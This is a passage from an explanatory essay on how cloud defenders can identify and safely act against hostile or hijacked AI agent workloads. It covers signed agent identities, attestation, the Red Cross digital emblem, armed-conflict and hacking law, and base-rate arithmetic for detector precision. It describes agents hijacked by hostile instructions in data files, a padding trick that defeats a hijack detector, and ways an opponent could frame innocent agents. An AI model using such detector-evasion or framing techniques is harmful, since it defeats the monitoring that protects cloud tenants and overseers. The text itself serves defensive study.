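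Amazon also concluded with moderate confidence that several separate groups linked to China were responsible. Cybernews lists four reasons: the operators wrote instructions in simplified Chinese, their systems used China's time zone, their choice of targets suited Chinese interests, and groups linked to China were the main users of their tools. These clues are not fully independent, because ARTEX comes from a Chinese developer and its users may have inherited its Chinese text and settings. The tool's origin doesn't explain the choice of targets as easily, particularly since some instructions told the agents to leave mainland China alone. But an operator elsewhere who wanted to appear Chinese could write the same instruction. Knowing the operators' nationality would still not identify which accounts to close.

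Speed can help show that an AI rather than a person is at work, but it is little help in identifying who owns the AI. Clubic's *Un agent IA a tenté de pirater un faux serveur d'AWS* (2026) describes an intruder that found fake keys on an Amazon decoy in 348 milliseconds, tried them within ten seconds and carried out 94 actions in under 13 minutes. Even so, Amazon had only moderate confidence that the intruder was an autonomous agent.

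### Evidence on the operator's machine

Only the machine that runs the agent's control software holds evidence of both the attack and the instructions behind it. The ten exposed ARTEX systems that Check Point examined held complete databases, including the operators' goals, the models in use and the steps the agents had taken. A defender with lawful access to such a machine can connect an attack to its instructions directly, without statistical matching.

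Programs such as Claude Code also log the user's instructions on the computer where they run. Cisco Talos' *Keep going bro you've got this* draws on a large collection of these logs. Some came from people writing malware or expanding criminal operations, but many others came from people researching security flaws or seeking bug bounties, the rewards companies pay for reporting such flaws.

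## Recognising benign and protected workloads

A defender can also look for workloads that must not be hit. Several schemes let the owner of a benign workload mark it in a way that strangers can check. A mark may establish who runs an agent or what it is allowed to do. The Red Cross is developing a mark for computers that the laws of war protect.

### Signed agent identities

The name that software gives to a website proves little, since anyone can imitate an AI company's crawler, as the thief who took hrbrmstr's planted keys did. Meunier and Major (2026), in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, propose that agents sign their requests instead. The agent's operator has a pair of linked keys. Only the private key can produce a signature, but anyone with the public key can check it. The scheme works as follows:

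1. The operator creates the keys, keeps the private one, and publishes the public one in a directory at a standard address on its own website.
2. It can also publish a "signature agent card". As Guerreiro, Kirazci and Meunier (2026) explain in *Registry and Signature Agent card for Web bot auth*, the card gives the agent's identity, purpose and keys, and how often it expects to send requests.
3. The agent's software signs each request and includes the location of the directory.
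4. The website that receives the request fetches the public key and checks the signature.
5. If the signature is valid, the website knows whose key signed the request and can apply its rules for that operator.

If AI companies signed all their crawlers' requests, a website could recognise the thief's imitations. A valid signature also gives the victim of a misbehaving agent someone to contact. But a hostile operator can also buy a domain name and publish keys, and the purpose on the card is only the operator's own description. Both documents were still drafts in 2026, so most honest agents sent unsigned requests.

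### Customer checks by cloud providers

A cloud provider needs to know who is renting its machines, whether or not those customers run agents. In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed a detailed procedure for identifying them. It would apply to American companies that rent out computing infrastructure and to foreign companies that resell their services.

Under the proposal, a provider would ask each new customer for a name, address, email address, telephone number and source of payment, and determine whether the customer was foreign. If so, it would have to verify the identities of the customer and the account's real owners, using documents or other records. If it could not, it would have to refuse, restrict or monitor the account. The provider would also record the network addresses from which the customer managed the account.

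These checks make it harder to replace many closed accounts, and they give the provider someone to contact before it suspends one. But the proposal would not require providers to verify American customers in the same way, so a hostile operator would have a reason to pose as one. Even a perfect check would identify only whoever opened the account, and someone else may be using its access keys.

### Attestation and the authorised task

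Attestation is signed evidence of what a machine or program is and what it is running. Typically, a chip calculates a fingerprint of the software as it loads and signs the fingerprint with a built-in key. A verifier then compares the fingerprint with a list of approved software. A match can show that a tenant runs an unaltered copy of a known agent. But like a scan for known programs, it cannot reveal hostile instructions that the agent receives later.

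Li, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Attestation is All You Need*, therefore check an agent's behaviour against its authorised task. They designed their system, AEGIS, for research clusters, large shared computers on which scientists from many projects run jobs side by side. It is meant to catch hijacked agents, such as one that has read hostile instructions in a data file. It works in five steps:

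1. The user writes a profile of the task, adapts a template, or has a language model draft a profile from the task description. The profile lists the files, tools and network destinations the agent may use, how much data it may send, and whether it may share data with other agents.
2. AEGIS ties the signed profile to the job's number, so that an attacker cannot substitute a more permissive one.
3. A monitor in the operating system records the files the agent opens, the programs it starts, its network connections and the amount of data it moves. Once a second, it signs these records and sends them to a central verifier.
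4. The verifier compares the records with the profile and with the activity of other agents. If one agent writes a file and another soon reads it, they may be passing stolen data between them.
5. Depending on how serious the violation is, AEGIS slows the job, withdraws its access to shared files, suspends it, or ends it and cancels its credentials.

Li, Niu and colleagues staged four kinds of attack on one server, three times each. AEGIS detected all of them, with a median delay of about half a second. The delay depended mostly on the reporting schedule, because the monitor reported once a second and the researchers launched each attack halfway between two reports. The delay fell to about 50 milliseconds when the monitor reported ten times a second, and rose to five seconds when it reported every ten seconds.

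The median amount of data that left before detection ranged from 50 to 519 bytes. In three of the four attacks, this was exactly the amount the same attack sent in a separate simulation, so the theft was probably complete before AEGIS detected it. A real attacker could send far more data in half a second.

AEGIS raised no false alarms in simulations of six benign workflows comprising 42 actions. At 95 per cent confidence, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 39 per cent of workflows, or 7 per cent of actions if the actions were independent. Real scientists also change their plans halfway through a job. If nobody updates the profile, ordinary work is flagged as a violation, and two colleagues who share a folder may be mistaken for people colluding to steal data.

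The AEGIS paper calls violations of a profile unambiguous. An agent either had permission to open a file or did not, but the profile itself may be wrong. The paper accepts that AEGIS is only as good as its profiles and recommends that people review them where security matters most. A violation is a good reason to withdraw access to the file, but a much weaker reason to end the job. AEGIS also needs control of the operating system, which a cloud provider normally lacks inside a tenant's virtual machine.

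### The Red Cross digital emblem

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) is developing a digital counterpart to the red cross on a hospital's roof. D'Cunha and Vignati (2026) explain in *IHL's lighthouse navigating towards a digital emblem* that it would mark digital assets that military and civilian medical services use only for medical purposes. It would also cover the ICRC, the International Federation of Red Cross and Red Crescent Societies, and some activities of the national societies. Like the painted cross, it would show that the law already protects what it marks, but it would not block an attack.

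After nearly four years of consultations, the ICRC settled on a design called the Authentic Digital Emblem, or ADEM, according to ICRC's *Modern Warfare; Timeless Emblems*. Linker (2026), in *ADEM Core Specification*, sets out the details. For a hospital, the process would run roughly as follows:

1. The hospital creates a pair of keys and obtains a certificate that links the public key to its website's name. The certificate goes into public logs, where anyone can inspect it.
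2. An authority, such as a government, signs an endorsement confirming that the key belongs to the hospital and that the hospital may issue emblems. The endorsement can limit which machines the hospital may mark and for how long.
3. The hospital signs the emblem, a short file that lists the protected domain names or network addresses and has an expiry date. The emblem in the specification's example lasts about 31 days.
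4. It publishes the emblem and the endorsement, for instance in the domain name system (DNS), the directory that computers use to turn website names into network addresses.
5. Anyone planning a strike looks up the emblem and checks the signatures. The check yields one of eight results, ranging from an unsigned emblem to one endorsed by an authority that the checker trusts.

Each country decides who may use the emblems under its authority, as it does with painted crosses. No international body approves individual emblems, and each checker decides which authorities to trust. Software can read the emblem, so an automated strike could include the check. Philippe Stoll of the ICRC makes this point about attackers in Swissinfo's *Inside Geneva's Summer Profiles*, and it applies equally to a defender's program that searches for a hostile AI.

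The check also has to be secret. *Digital Emblems* (Fainchtein, Linker and colleagues, 2026) points out that armed forces will not look for an emblem if doing so warns the target of an attack. An army could even put emblems on its own servers to detect an attacker checking for them. The earlier *Problem Statement for a Digital Emblem* (Linker, 2024) proposed a solution in which machines send out their emblems without being asked.

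Checking for an emblem in the DNS requires sending a query, and *DNS Architecture Considerations for Digital Emblems* (Reid, 2026) describes how far that query can be hidden. A computer normally sends it to a resolver, a server that looks up names for many users and can see who asked about which name. The target's own DNS server normally sees only the resolver's address, but many resolvers can pass on part of the user's address. Encryption prevents eavesdroppers from reading the query, and a relay can hide the user's address from the resolver.

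Reid also wants emblems to have their own type of DNS record, because the general-purpose type that ADEM's current design uses is already crowded. A dedicated type would be tidier, but it might make checks more conspicuous. Ordinary visitors to a hospital's website have no reason to request its emblem, so the hospital's DNS server could recognise each request for that record as a check, even without knowing who made it.

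In 2026, the emblem was still far from a finished standard. Swissinfo's *The Red Cross plans to extend its protection to cyberspace* reports that the ICRC presented a prototype on 9 July and expects testing to take several years. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, had adopted only a list of requirements, and ADEM was still an individual proposal, as the IETF's *Digital Emblems (diem)* shows. Slides for a 23 July meeting (IETF, 2026) show that the group was still receiving comments on the requirements and was only about to start on the technical architecture. The International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, plans a technical report for January 2028, according to its *Digital International Humanitarian Law Emblems*. States would also have to put the emblem into treaty law.

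### Hijacked, unmarked and conspicuous machines

A hijacked workload still carries its host's identifying marks. A website will accept a hijacked agent's signature because the agent still has its owner's key. If OpenAI's agents had attacked from a marked hospital server instead of a Modal customer's container, the server's emblem would have stayed valid during the attack.

Linker's 2024 problem statement for the emblem gives only a partial answer. A checker can also observe whether a machine behaves like a medical one, and signatures make it possible to hold people accountable for misuse. This would help against a government that marked its censorship equipment or a hosting company that marked all its servers, but it would help less with a hijacked hospital, which has done nothing wrong.

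An army might also disguise its own machines as protected ones. *Oblivious Digital Tokens* (Liskij, Ding et al., 2025) shows that an administrator could give a military computer the address of a protected one, or route its traffic through the protected machine. In the paper's solution, a secure area of the protected machine's processor adds signed evidence to every encrypted connection the machine opens. To check a computer, the attacking force first breaks into it and plants a small program, which connects to a server the force controls. The evidence shows whether the program is running on protected hardware. Since every connection carries such evidence, nobody can tell which connections are checks. This adds about 144 milliseconds to each connection.

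A private defender can't lawfully use this method on someone else's computer, because it begins with a break-in. Liskij and colleagues also leave out attacks launched from protected devices, as in the case of the hijacked hospital. In that case, the emblem still gives the defender a reason to call the hospital and to remove only the intruder's program.

The absence of a mark does not make a workload hostile. Swissinfo quotes Stéphane Duguin, who heads the Geneva foundation Protect.ngo, as saying that nobody yet knows what the emblem will cost and that some organisations may lack the money or skills to use it. Many aid organisations use their own logos instead of a red cross. Fainchtein and colleagues note that combatants must spare a hospital with such a logo if they can reasonably understand what it means. A faulty mark is also weak evidence of hostility, since someone may have tampered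 with it in transit.

Shared computers are a more basic problem, because the emblem is allowed only on infrastructure used solely for protected purposes. Under ADEM's rules, an emblem for a domain name covers every network address listed for that name and any program reachable there. If a hospital's website shares an address with thousands of unrelated sites, the emblem would cover them too, so the hospital apparently could not use one. The hospital could mark a rented virtual machine that had its own address, but not the physical server running it, which also runs other tenants' programs. A defender about to switch off that server might therefore find no emblem on it, even though a hospital depended on it.

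A public mark may also attract attackers. Laurent Gisel of the ICRC told Swissinfo that some people might have had the same fear about military ambulances in 1864, when the emblem was adopted, but that visibility turned out to protect them. The comparison is only partly reassuring, because armies could expect the enemy to spare their ambulances in return, whereas a criminal who extorts money from hospitals has nothing similar to gain. Duguin also warns of states that deliberately target aid organisations.

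The designers also reply that an organisation can take the emblem down whenever it seems too risky. However, ADEM's certificates all contain the same recognisable label and are held in public logs, so anyone could search for organisations that had set up emblems, including those that later removed them. This adds little risk for a large hospital, which is easy to find anyway, but it could matter a lot for a small aid group in a war zone.

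Stoll makes a more modest case for the emblem in Swissinfo's *How do the Geneva conventions work in a cyber war?*, arguing that attackers who hit a marked machine could no longer claim they didn't know it was protected.

### Duties in armed conflict

The law of armed conflict governs fighting between states, or involving organised armed groups. A strike on an AI that no human directs may fall outside it, unless the strike is part of such a conflict. The main treaty text on targeting is the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, adopted in 1977. Four of its rules bear directly on identification:

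- Distinction (Article 48): attackers must distinguish civilians from combatants, and civilian objects from military objectives.
- Military objectives (Article 52): an object is a lawful target only if it makes an effective contribution to military action and striking it offers a definite military advantage.
- Verification (Article 57): those who plan an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective and has no special protection. They must cancel or suspend the attack if this turns out to be wrong.
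- Doubt (Articles 50 and 52): a person whose status is in doubt counts as a civilian. If an object normally has a civilian use, such as a school, attackers must presume that it is not serving military action.

Not everyone accepts the last rule in full. The United States has not ratified the protocol, and its Defense Department used to deny that other law required such a presumption. In 2023, the department revised its manual to tell commanders to presume that people and objects are civilian unless the available information indicates otherwise. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017), a non-binding study by international lawyers of how the law applies to cyber operations, is weaker on objects. It requires a "careful assessment" before an attacker concludes that a normally civilian object has a military use.

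Lawyers also disagree about how much of the infrastructure becomes a target when it has both civilian and military uses. According to the Tallinn Manual, a computer or network with both uses is a military objective, though attackers must still weigh the expected harm to civilians against the military advantage. If nobody can tell which route military messages will take, the manual's experts would accept the whole network as an objective, as they would a road system. But the manual forbids treating clearly separate military targets within mainly civilian infrastructure as a single target if doing so would harm civilians. On a cloud server where one tenant works for an army, this suggests striking only that tenant's virtual machine.

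Another dispute is over which operations count as attacks. D'Cunha and Vignati report that some states do not consider loss of function alone an attack, and that there is no agreement on whether data counts as an object. On the narrowest view, shutting down a civilian company's account or deleting its files might not trigger the rules on attacks.

Medical services have broader protection, because parties to a conflict must "respect and protect" them, which also rules out interfering with their work. D'Cunha and Vignati therefore regard deleting or encrypting patient data as a violation whichever view is right. A hospital can lose its protection if it is used outside its medical role to harm the enemy, but the enemy must first give a warning and, where appropriate, a reasonable time to comply. If the hospital doesn't know that someone has hijacked its server, a warning may be the quickest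 way to get the intruder removed.

### What private defenders may do

In peacetime, ordinary criminal law applies. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a crime to obtain information by intentionally entering a computer without authorisation, or to intentionally damage one by sending it harmful code. It has no exception for victims who strike back. The Convention on Cybercrime, a treaty that dozens of countries have joined, requires its members to outlaw similar acts.

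A company may act on its own machines, and a cloud provider may suspend an account if the customer's contract allows it. In July 2026, Hugging Face could therefore disconnect its own workers, and Modal could act on the container on its platform. Hugging Face could not lawfully have broken into that container, even though the attack was coming from it. In 2015, Congress gave companies legal protection for "defensive measures", but not for those that would destroy, enter without permission or substantially harm other people's systems. Officials can do more, since a court can let them remove hostile software from private machines.

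The Active Cyber Defense Certainty Act was introduced in Congress in 2017 and again in 2019 but never passed. It would have given victims of cyberattacks a defence against criminal charges if they entered an attacker's computer to identify the attacker, disrupt the attack or watch what the attacker did, provided they notified the FBI first. It would not have let them destroy other people's data or do more than reconnaissance on an intermediary's computer, and the owners of wrongly targeted machines could still have sued. In the Hugging Face case, the Modal customer's container would presumably have counted as an intermediary's computer, so under the bill Hugging Face could have looked inside but not shut it down.

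A bill that Representative David Schweikert introduced in August 2025 would go further by letting the president issue letters of marque, the licences that governments once gave to privateers. These would allow private operations abroad against people the president judged to be part of a cybercriminal enterprise. The president would decide who was a criminal, but the licence holder would still have to work out which computers belonged to that person and which to another victim. Unless Congress passes such a law, an American company that traces an attack to someone else's computer has to ask the owner, the provider or the authorities to stop it.

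## How sure to be before striking

Even with the right to act on a machine, a defender needs evidence that a workload is hostile before striking it. How strong that evidence must be depends on how likely the workload is to be hostile and on how the harm of a mistaken strike compares with the benefit of a correct one. The defender can estimate both with simple arithmetic, although some of the inputs will be guesses.

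### Why most alarms are false

Suppose a cloud provider runs a million workloads, 50 of them hostile, and tests them all. The test has a true positive rate of 95 per cent and a false positive rate of 1 per cent. On average it flags about 48 hostile workloads (95 per cent of 50) and 10,000 benign ones (1 per cent of 999,950). Its precision is about 0.5 per cent, so a provider that struck every flagged workload would hit about 210 benign workloads for each hostile one it stopped.

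Bayes' rule, a theorem about how evidence should change a probability, gives the answer for any set of figures. If b is the base rate, t the true positive rate and f the false positive rate, then:

precision = (b × t) ÷ (b × t + (1 − b) × f)

The product b × t is the share of all workloads that are hostile and flagged, while (1 − b) × f is the share that are benign and flagged. Because b is only 0.00005 here, the benign share is far larger. Even a test that caught every hostile workload would have a precision of only 0.5 per cent. To reach 90 per cent, the test could flag only about five benign workloads in the whole cloud, a false positive rate of about 1 in 190,000.

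Even that rate may be too high if the provider repeats the test. Five false alarms an hour add up to 3,600 in a 30-day month.

The provider also wouldn't know that there were 50 hostile workloads. If there were five, precision would be 0.05 per cent, and if there were 500, it would be 4.5 per cent. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026), a paper on testing defences against AI deception, therefore recommends reporting precision for a range of plausible base rates.

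Ignoring the base rate when judging an alarm is called the base-rate fallacy. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, applied the idea to computer break-ins. He imagined a small office network that logged a million events a day, 20 of them from two break-ins. Even if a detector caught every break-in and had a false positive rate of 1 in 100,000, only two thirds of its alarms would be real. At 1 in 1,000, about 2 per cent would be real, and he expected staff to have stopped responding by then. His figures were assumptions, but the conclusion holds whenever attacks are rare. Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, revisited the journal version, Axelsson (2000), and found that the field still had no clear idea how low a "low" false alarm rate must be.

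Detectors for AI agents have the same problem. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, examined 11 published evaluations and found that attacks or anomalies made up between 16 and 86 per cent of the test cases. They then tested several detectors. One ranked a hijacked session above a benign one 88 per cent of the time, but if 2 per cent of sessions were hijacked, it would raise 12 false alerts for every true one.

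Benign look-alikes made this worse. The detector flagged 39 per cent of the benign sessions that the test's designers had made to look suspicious, compared with 12 per cent of ordinary ones. Its precision could therefore be anywhere from 4 to 12 per cent, depending on what share of the benign sessions were look-alikes. A provider whose customers include many security companies should expect precision near the bottom of that range.

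A stricter setting can reduce false alarms only up to a point. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) notes that some detectors give their highest possible score to some benign cases. If a detector does this for 1 in 1,000 benign cases, no setting that flags anything can have a lower false positive rate, so a defender who requires 1 in 190,000 needs another kind of evidence.

### Combining independent evidence

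Odds make it easier to add evidence. With 50 hostile workloads in a million, the odds that a randomly chosen one is hostile are 1 to 19,999. The likelihood ratio of a piece of evidence is the probability of seeing it if the workload is hostile, divided by the probability of seeing it if the workload is benign. For the test above, that is 0.95 ÷ 0.01, or 95. Multiplying the earlier odds by the likelihood ratio gives the new odds, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* (2021) explains for criminal trials. Here, the new odds are 95 to 19,999, or about 1 to 210.

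If the provider has other tests with the same error rates, and their mistakes are independent, it can multiply the odds by 95 again for each one a workload fails. The table shows the results of flagging only workloads that fail every test.

| Number of tests | Hostile workloads flagged | Benign workloads flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 47.5 | 10,000 | 0.5 per cent |
| Two | 45.1 | 100 | 31 per cent |
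| Three | 42.9 | 1 | 98 per cent |

Three mediocre tests are enough to turn a very inaccurate list into a very accurate one, though they miss about five more hostile workloads. But this works only if the tests make different mistakes. Suppose that 1,000 of the 10,000 innocent tenants in the first row are authorised security testers, whose work every test flags as an attack. After three tests, about 43 hostile workloads and 1,000 security testers remain. The list is then only 4 per cent accurate, although the provider believes it is 98 per cent accurate.

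Courts have made this mistake. In the British case of Sally Clark, whose two baby sons had died suddenly, a paediatrician testified that the chance of one such death in a family like hers was 1 in 8,543, and squared that to get 1 in 73 million for two. Squaring assumes the deaths were independent, but a genetic or environmental cause that affects one child may well affect a sibling too. Clark was convicted of murder and later cleared on appeal.

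More data of the same kind may not make an alarm more reliable. *Fingerprinting the Dispatchers behind Distributed Model Extraction* (Khilar, 2026) studies operators who copy a commercial AI model by sending it questions through thousands of accounts. The timing of the requests can show that one program is distributing work among many accounts, but a legitimate company that shares a queue of jobs among its accounts produces the same pattern. If there are ten such companies for each hostile operator, only 9 per cent of alarms based on timing will be right, and watching for longer won't change that. Khilar therefore recommends confirming the alarm with evidence from another source, such as payment records or the content of the requests.

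Software that combines evidence can also give overconfident estimates. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, explains that a common type of classifier treats every clue as independent, so its probabilities tend to be too close to 0 or 1, though it usually ranks cases in the right order. A defender can use its scores to decide which accounts to examine first, but shouldn't read a score of 0.99 as a 99 per cent chance that an account is hostile.

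Even a well-calibrated score depends on the base rate in the training data. If half the examples were hostile, a score of 99 per cent represents a likelihood ratio of 99. On the cloud with 50 hostile workloads in a million, the same workload would have only a 0.5 per cent chance of being hostile. Elkan gives a formula for adjusting the score to a new base rate. It assumes that hostile and benign workloads otherwise resemble those in the training data.

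Testing fewer workloads can also improve precision. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* suggests checking only high-value decisions, where attacks should be more common. If the provider could pick out 10,000 workloads that included 40 of the 50 hostile ones, a single test would flag 38 hostile and about 100 benign workloads, a precision of 28 per cent. But the other ten hostile workloads would never be tested, and the gain would shrink if the traits used to pick the 10,000 also made the benign ones among them more likely to be flagged.

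### Searching with two canaries

A canary search that demands more evidence misses more of the conversations it is meant to find. When Chocron and colleagues required six of nine properties to match, they found 79 per cent of marked conversations and wrongly matched 0.20 per cent of unmarked ones. If 10,000 sessions were active and one belonged to the attacker, the search would produce about 20 false matches. The vendor would have about 21 accounts to consider, with a 21 per cent chance that the attacker's was not among them.

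The authority could then plant a second canary, with a new random combination of properties, and ask for sessions that match both. If the errors are independent, the probability that an innocent session matches both is 0.002 × 0.002, so the expected number of false matches falls from 20 to 0.04. A session that matched both would have about a 94 per cent chance of being the attacker's. But the attacker's session would match both only 62 per cent of the time (0.79 × 0.79).

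Accepting a match on either canary would find the attacker 96 per cent of the time and leave about 40 false matches. A vendor might reasonably use this looser rule to decide which sessions a person should read, and the stricter one to decide which account to suspend.

The two canaries' errors may not be independent, though. Each canary used nine properties from a list of 30, so two random draws share 2.7 properties on average. A long conversation is also more likely to match either draw by chance. If one in ten of the first 20 false matches also matched the second canary, two benign sessions would remain, and a double match would be correct only 24 per cent of the time. Drawing the second set from the 21 unused properties would remove the overlap but not the effect of length.

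### The decision threshold

How high the probability must be depends on what is at stake. Let p be the probability that a workload is hostile, B the benefit of stopping a hostile workload, and C the harm of hitting a benign tenant, all compared with doing nothing. Striking has an expected benefit of p × B and an expected harm of (1 − p) × C. The benefit is larger when:

p > C ÷ (B + C)

If B is 20 and C is 1, the threshold is 1 ÷ 21, or about 5 per cent. If C is 100, it is 100 ÷ 120, or 83 per cent. Only the ratio of B to C matters, so the units are arbitrary. The next table applies the rule to the three levels of precision from the earlier table, assuming that the tests are independent. It keeps B at 20, although in practice a milder strike would usually do less good as well as less harm.

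| Harm of hitting a benign tenant (C) | Threshold | After one test (0.5 per cent) | After two tests (31 per cent) | After three tests (98 per cent) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, such as a brief slowdown | 5 per cent | Leave alone | Strike | Strike |
| 10, such as a day's suspension | 33 per cent | Leave alone | Leave alone | Strike |
| 100, such as deleted data | 83 per cent | Leave alone | Leave alone | Strike |

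It can therefore be right to act against a workload that is probably innocent. Elkan gives the example of a bank refusing a large card payment that is most likely legitimate, because a wrong refusal only annoys the customer, while a fraud could cost the bank the whole sum.

Elkan also warns against measuring costs from different starting points. A defender might count the damage a hostile workload would do as a cost of leaving it alone, then count it again as a benefit of striking. That would double B and make strikes look more attractive than they are.

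B is often smaller than it looks. If an agent can restart on another stolen account within minutes, a strike stops it for only those few minutes. When C is 1, a fall in B from 20 to 2 raises the threshold for striking from 5 to 33 per cent.

The defender can also wait. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* notes that responding to every alarm is expensive and ignoring them all makes the detector useless, and proposes policies that set how long to wait before responding. Waiting is worthwhile if new evidence is likely to change the decision and the workload can do little damage in the meantime.

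### Harm when the identification is right

The rule so far assumes that a correct strike harms nobody innocent. On shared computers, that is often false. If K is the harm that a strike does to co-tenants whether or not the target is hostile, the threshold becomes:

p > (C + K) ÷ (B + C)

If B is 20 and C is 1, a K of 5 raises the threshold from 5 to 29 per cent. If K is as large as B, the threshold reaches 100 per cent, and no amount of evidence justifies the strike. For example, it would be wrong to switch off a server to stop a cryptocurrency-mining agent if a hospital's emergency records ran on the same machine, however certain the provider was that the agent was hostile.

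Such harm can occur even within a single account. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes a network of more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts that mixed requests meant to copy Anthropic's models with requests from unrelated customers. Closing the fraudulent accounts would be correct, but it would also cut off those customers, some of whom may not have known how their supplier got access.

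A more precise weapon reduces K but not C. Even a program that deletes exactly one workload and leaves everything else on the server untouched causes only collateral damage if the defender picks the wrong workload. If the defender used it on every workload that failed the single test above, it would delete about 210 innocent workloads for each hostile one.

A cruder weapon could do less damage than a more precise one if its targets were identified more accurately. Suppose a provider switches off whole servers, each shared by 20 tenants, but only when all three independent tests point to a hostile workload there. The provider would interrupt about 20 innocent tenants for each hostile workload it stopped. Vendors who call a weapon "surgical" usually mean that it does little harm around the target, but a buyer also needs to know how often the target is actually hostile.

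### One wrong rule, applied thousands of times

The threshold applies to one strike at a time, which can mislead a defender who automates the decision. A program makes the same mistake in every case that fits its rule, whereas ten analysts who judge cases separately will make different mistakes, and one may notice another's.

Abbasi and colleagues show how suddenly this can happen. One of their detectors read the sequence of tools an agent had used, such as email or payment services. When they hid the names of all the tools, so that the detector treated them as unfamiliar, its false positive rate rose from 4.5 to 74 per cent. Its training data had included no unfamiliar tools, and encountering one made it more likely to classify a benign session as hostile. If 20,000 benign tenants adopted a new tool in the same week, a detector with this fault could flag almost 15,000 of them.

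The researchers largely fixed the problem by hiding a random fifth of the tool names during training. The false positive rate then stayed between 5 and 7 per cent. But they knew which change to test for, and a provider may learn about the next change only when customers complain.

A false accusation can also spread to more accounts. Khilar's method can start with a few accounts that other evidence has linked to a hostile operator and use timing to find the rest. Given a fifth of a legitimate company's access keys, it identified the others without a mistake. If the first accusation were false, the method would therefore lead the defender to all of the company's keys.

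Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) says that the company banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, for violations that include using its products from unsupported countries. About 398,000 users appealed, and 42,000 of them won. In the previous half-year, Anthropic banned 1.45 million accounts and reversed 1,700 bans on appeal. The success rate of appeals rose from 3 to 11 per cent, which could mean that more bans were mistaken or that reviewers became more generous.

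The reversals amount to 0.4 per cent of the 2026 bans, but that probably understates the mistakes, because about 96 per cent of the banned users never appealed. Some were surely guilty and knew it, while others may have found it easier to open a new account or go to a competitor. If the users who didn't appeal were banned by mistake only a tenth as often as those who did, there would be about 116,000 further mistakes. A defender who wants to know its error rate has to review a random sample of all its strikes, including those nobody complains about.

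### When the opponent provokes the mistake

A hostile AI, or the person behind it, can also cause false alarms on purpose. If it knows which signs a defender looks for, it can make innocent workloads show them. For example, it could send traffic from a hijacked hospital server to an address the defender associates with attacks, or copy a web page containing a canary into messages that other people's agents will read. The canary would then appear in the logs of innocent accounts, although Chocron and colleagues assume that an attacker can't force an honest vendor to report a false match.

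An opponent that makes innocent workloads look hostile gains whether or not the provider keeps striking. After three independent tests, the provider in the earlier example had about 43 hostile workloads and one benign one on its list. If the opponent made 200 innocent workloads fail the same tests, precision would fall from 98 to 18 per cent. The provider would then shut down 200 innocent customers if it kept striking, or leave the 43 hostile workloads running if it noticed the problem and stopped.

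Evidence that is easy to fake should therefore get a likelihood ratio closer to 1, especially once the opponent knows that such evidence leads to strikes. Abbasi and colleagues found that adding 1,200 characters of padding to the text that hijacked an agent cut one detector's true positive rate from 77 to 3 per cent, because the detector treated short texts as suspicious. They tested padding only as a way to evade detection, but the same weakness might let an attacker frame an innocent agent by feeding it short texts.

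Repeated false alarms also wear down the people who answer them. Axelsson mentions old security lore that the best time to get past an electronic alarm is during the working day, when guards are used to it going off by accident. An opponent could set off false alarms for a week before the real attack.

Mistaken strikes may also weaken deterrence. *In Dubio Pro Reo* (Nicita and Rizzolli, 2013) starts from a standard economic model in which convicting the innocent harms deterrence as much, at the margin, as acquitting the guilty, because people gain less by obeying the law if they may be punished anyway. A hosting company that expected to be cut off whatever it did would have less reason to spend money on removing hostile customers. This matters only where there is a person or company to deter, and an AI determined to keep running might not respond to such incentives at all.

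### Whether a catastrophe justifies more mistakes

The threshold falls as B grows. Suppose a hostile AI might kill millions of people, so that stopping one of its workloads is worth 1,000,000 on a scale where the harm of deleting an innocent tenant's data is 100. The threshold is then 0.01 per cent, so the single test with a precision of 0.5 per cent would be good enough, and the provider should delete all 10,000 flagged workloads.

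There is a serious case for striking on weaker evidence. A company can be compensated for lost data, but a catastrophe cannot be reversed. Gathering better evidence takes time, during which the AI may spread. Stricter tests also miss more hostile workloads, which is a serious problem if a single survivor can start again. Assuming that misses are independent, the chance of catching all 50 hostile workloads falls from about 8 per cent when a strike requires one positive test to less than 0.1 per cent when it requires three.

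But the same figures also weaken the argument. If one survivor is enough to restart the attack, deleting 10,000 innocent workloads still fails to stop it 92 per cent of the time. B is the strike's expected benefit, which may be far less than the size of the catastrophe. A defender who multiplies the number of lives at stake by a realistic chance of saving them may find that the threshold is not so low.

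The harm also grows faster than the number of mistakes, and a strike that hits enough innocent workloads could itself be a disaster. Adding up 10,000 separate losses would underestimate the total, because each tenant copes less well when others are hit too. A hospital that loses its computers can send patients to the next hospital, but not if that one has lost its computers too.

A very large B can make evidence irrelevant. If B, the value of stopping a hostile workload, is about two million on the same scale, the threshold falls to 0.005 per cent, which is the base rate. Following the rule would then mean deleting every workload in the cloud without testing any of them. Someone who believes that humanity is about to be destroyed might accept that, but everyone else has reason to distrust decisions that rest almost entirely on an estimate of B, particularly since an opponent could try to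 inflate the estimate by faking signs of a catastrophe.

Some people object to striking on statistics alone, however high the probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a thought experiment in which 99 of 100 prisoners in a yard kill a guard, and nothing shows which one took no part. A prisoner chosen at random is 99 per cent likely to be guilty, yet most people think it would be wrong to convict him on that basis. Likewise, a tenant might fairly complain if a provider deleted its data only because 99 per cent of the customers of the same hosting company were hostile.

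Philosophers disagree about whether this intuition is sound, since all evidence relies on generalisations to some extent. A strike is also meant to prevent harm rather than to punish, so it need not meet the standard for a criminal conviction. The objection is weak against pausing a workload for ten minutes while someone checks, but much stronger against destroying it. The case for tolerating mistakes in an emergency is also strongest for a pause, because C is so small that the threshold is low even if B is not enormous.

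## Confirming the target and acting in steps

A defender who suspects a workload can usually take several milder actions before deciding whether to destroy it, and most of them also produce evidence. By starting with the least harmful, the defender may discover a mistake while it is still easy to correct.

### From suspicion to deletion

The table lists eight steps for a cloud provider that suspects one rented virtual machine. An outside defender can take the first three using its own records, but normally needs the provider's help for the rest.

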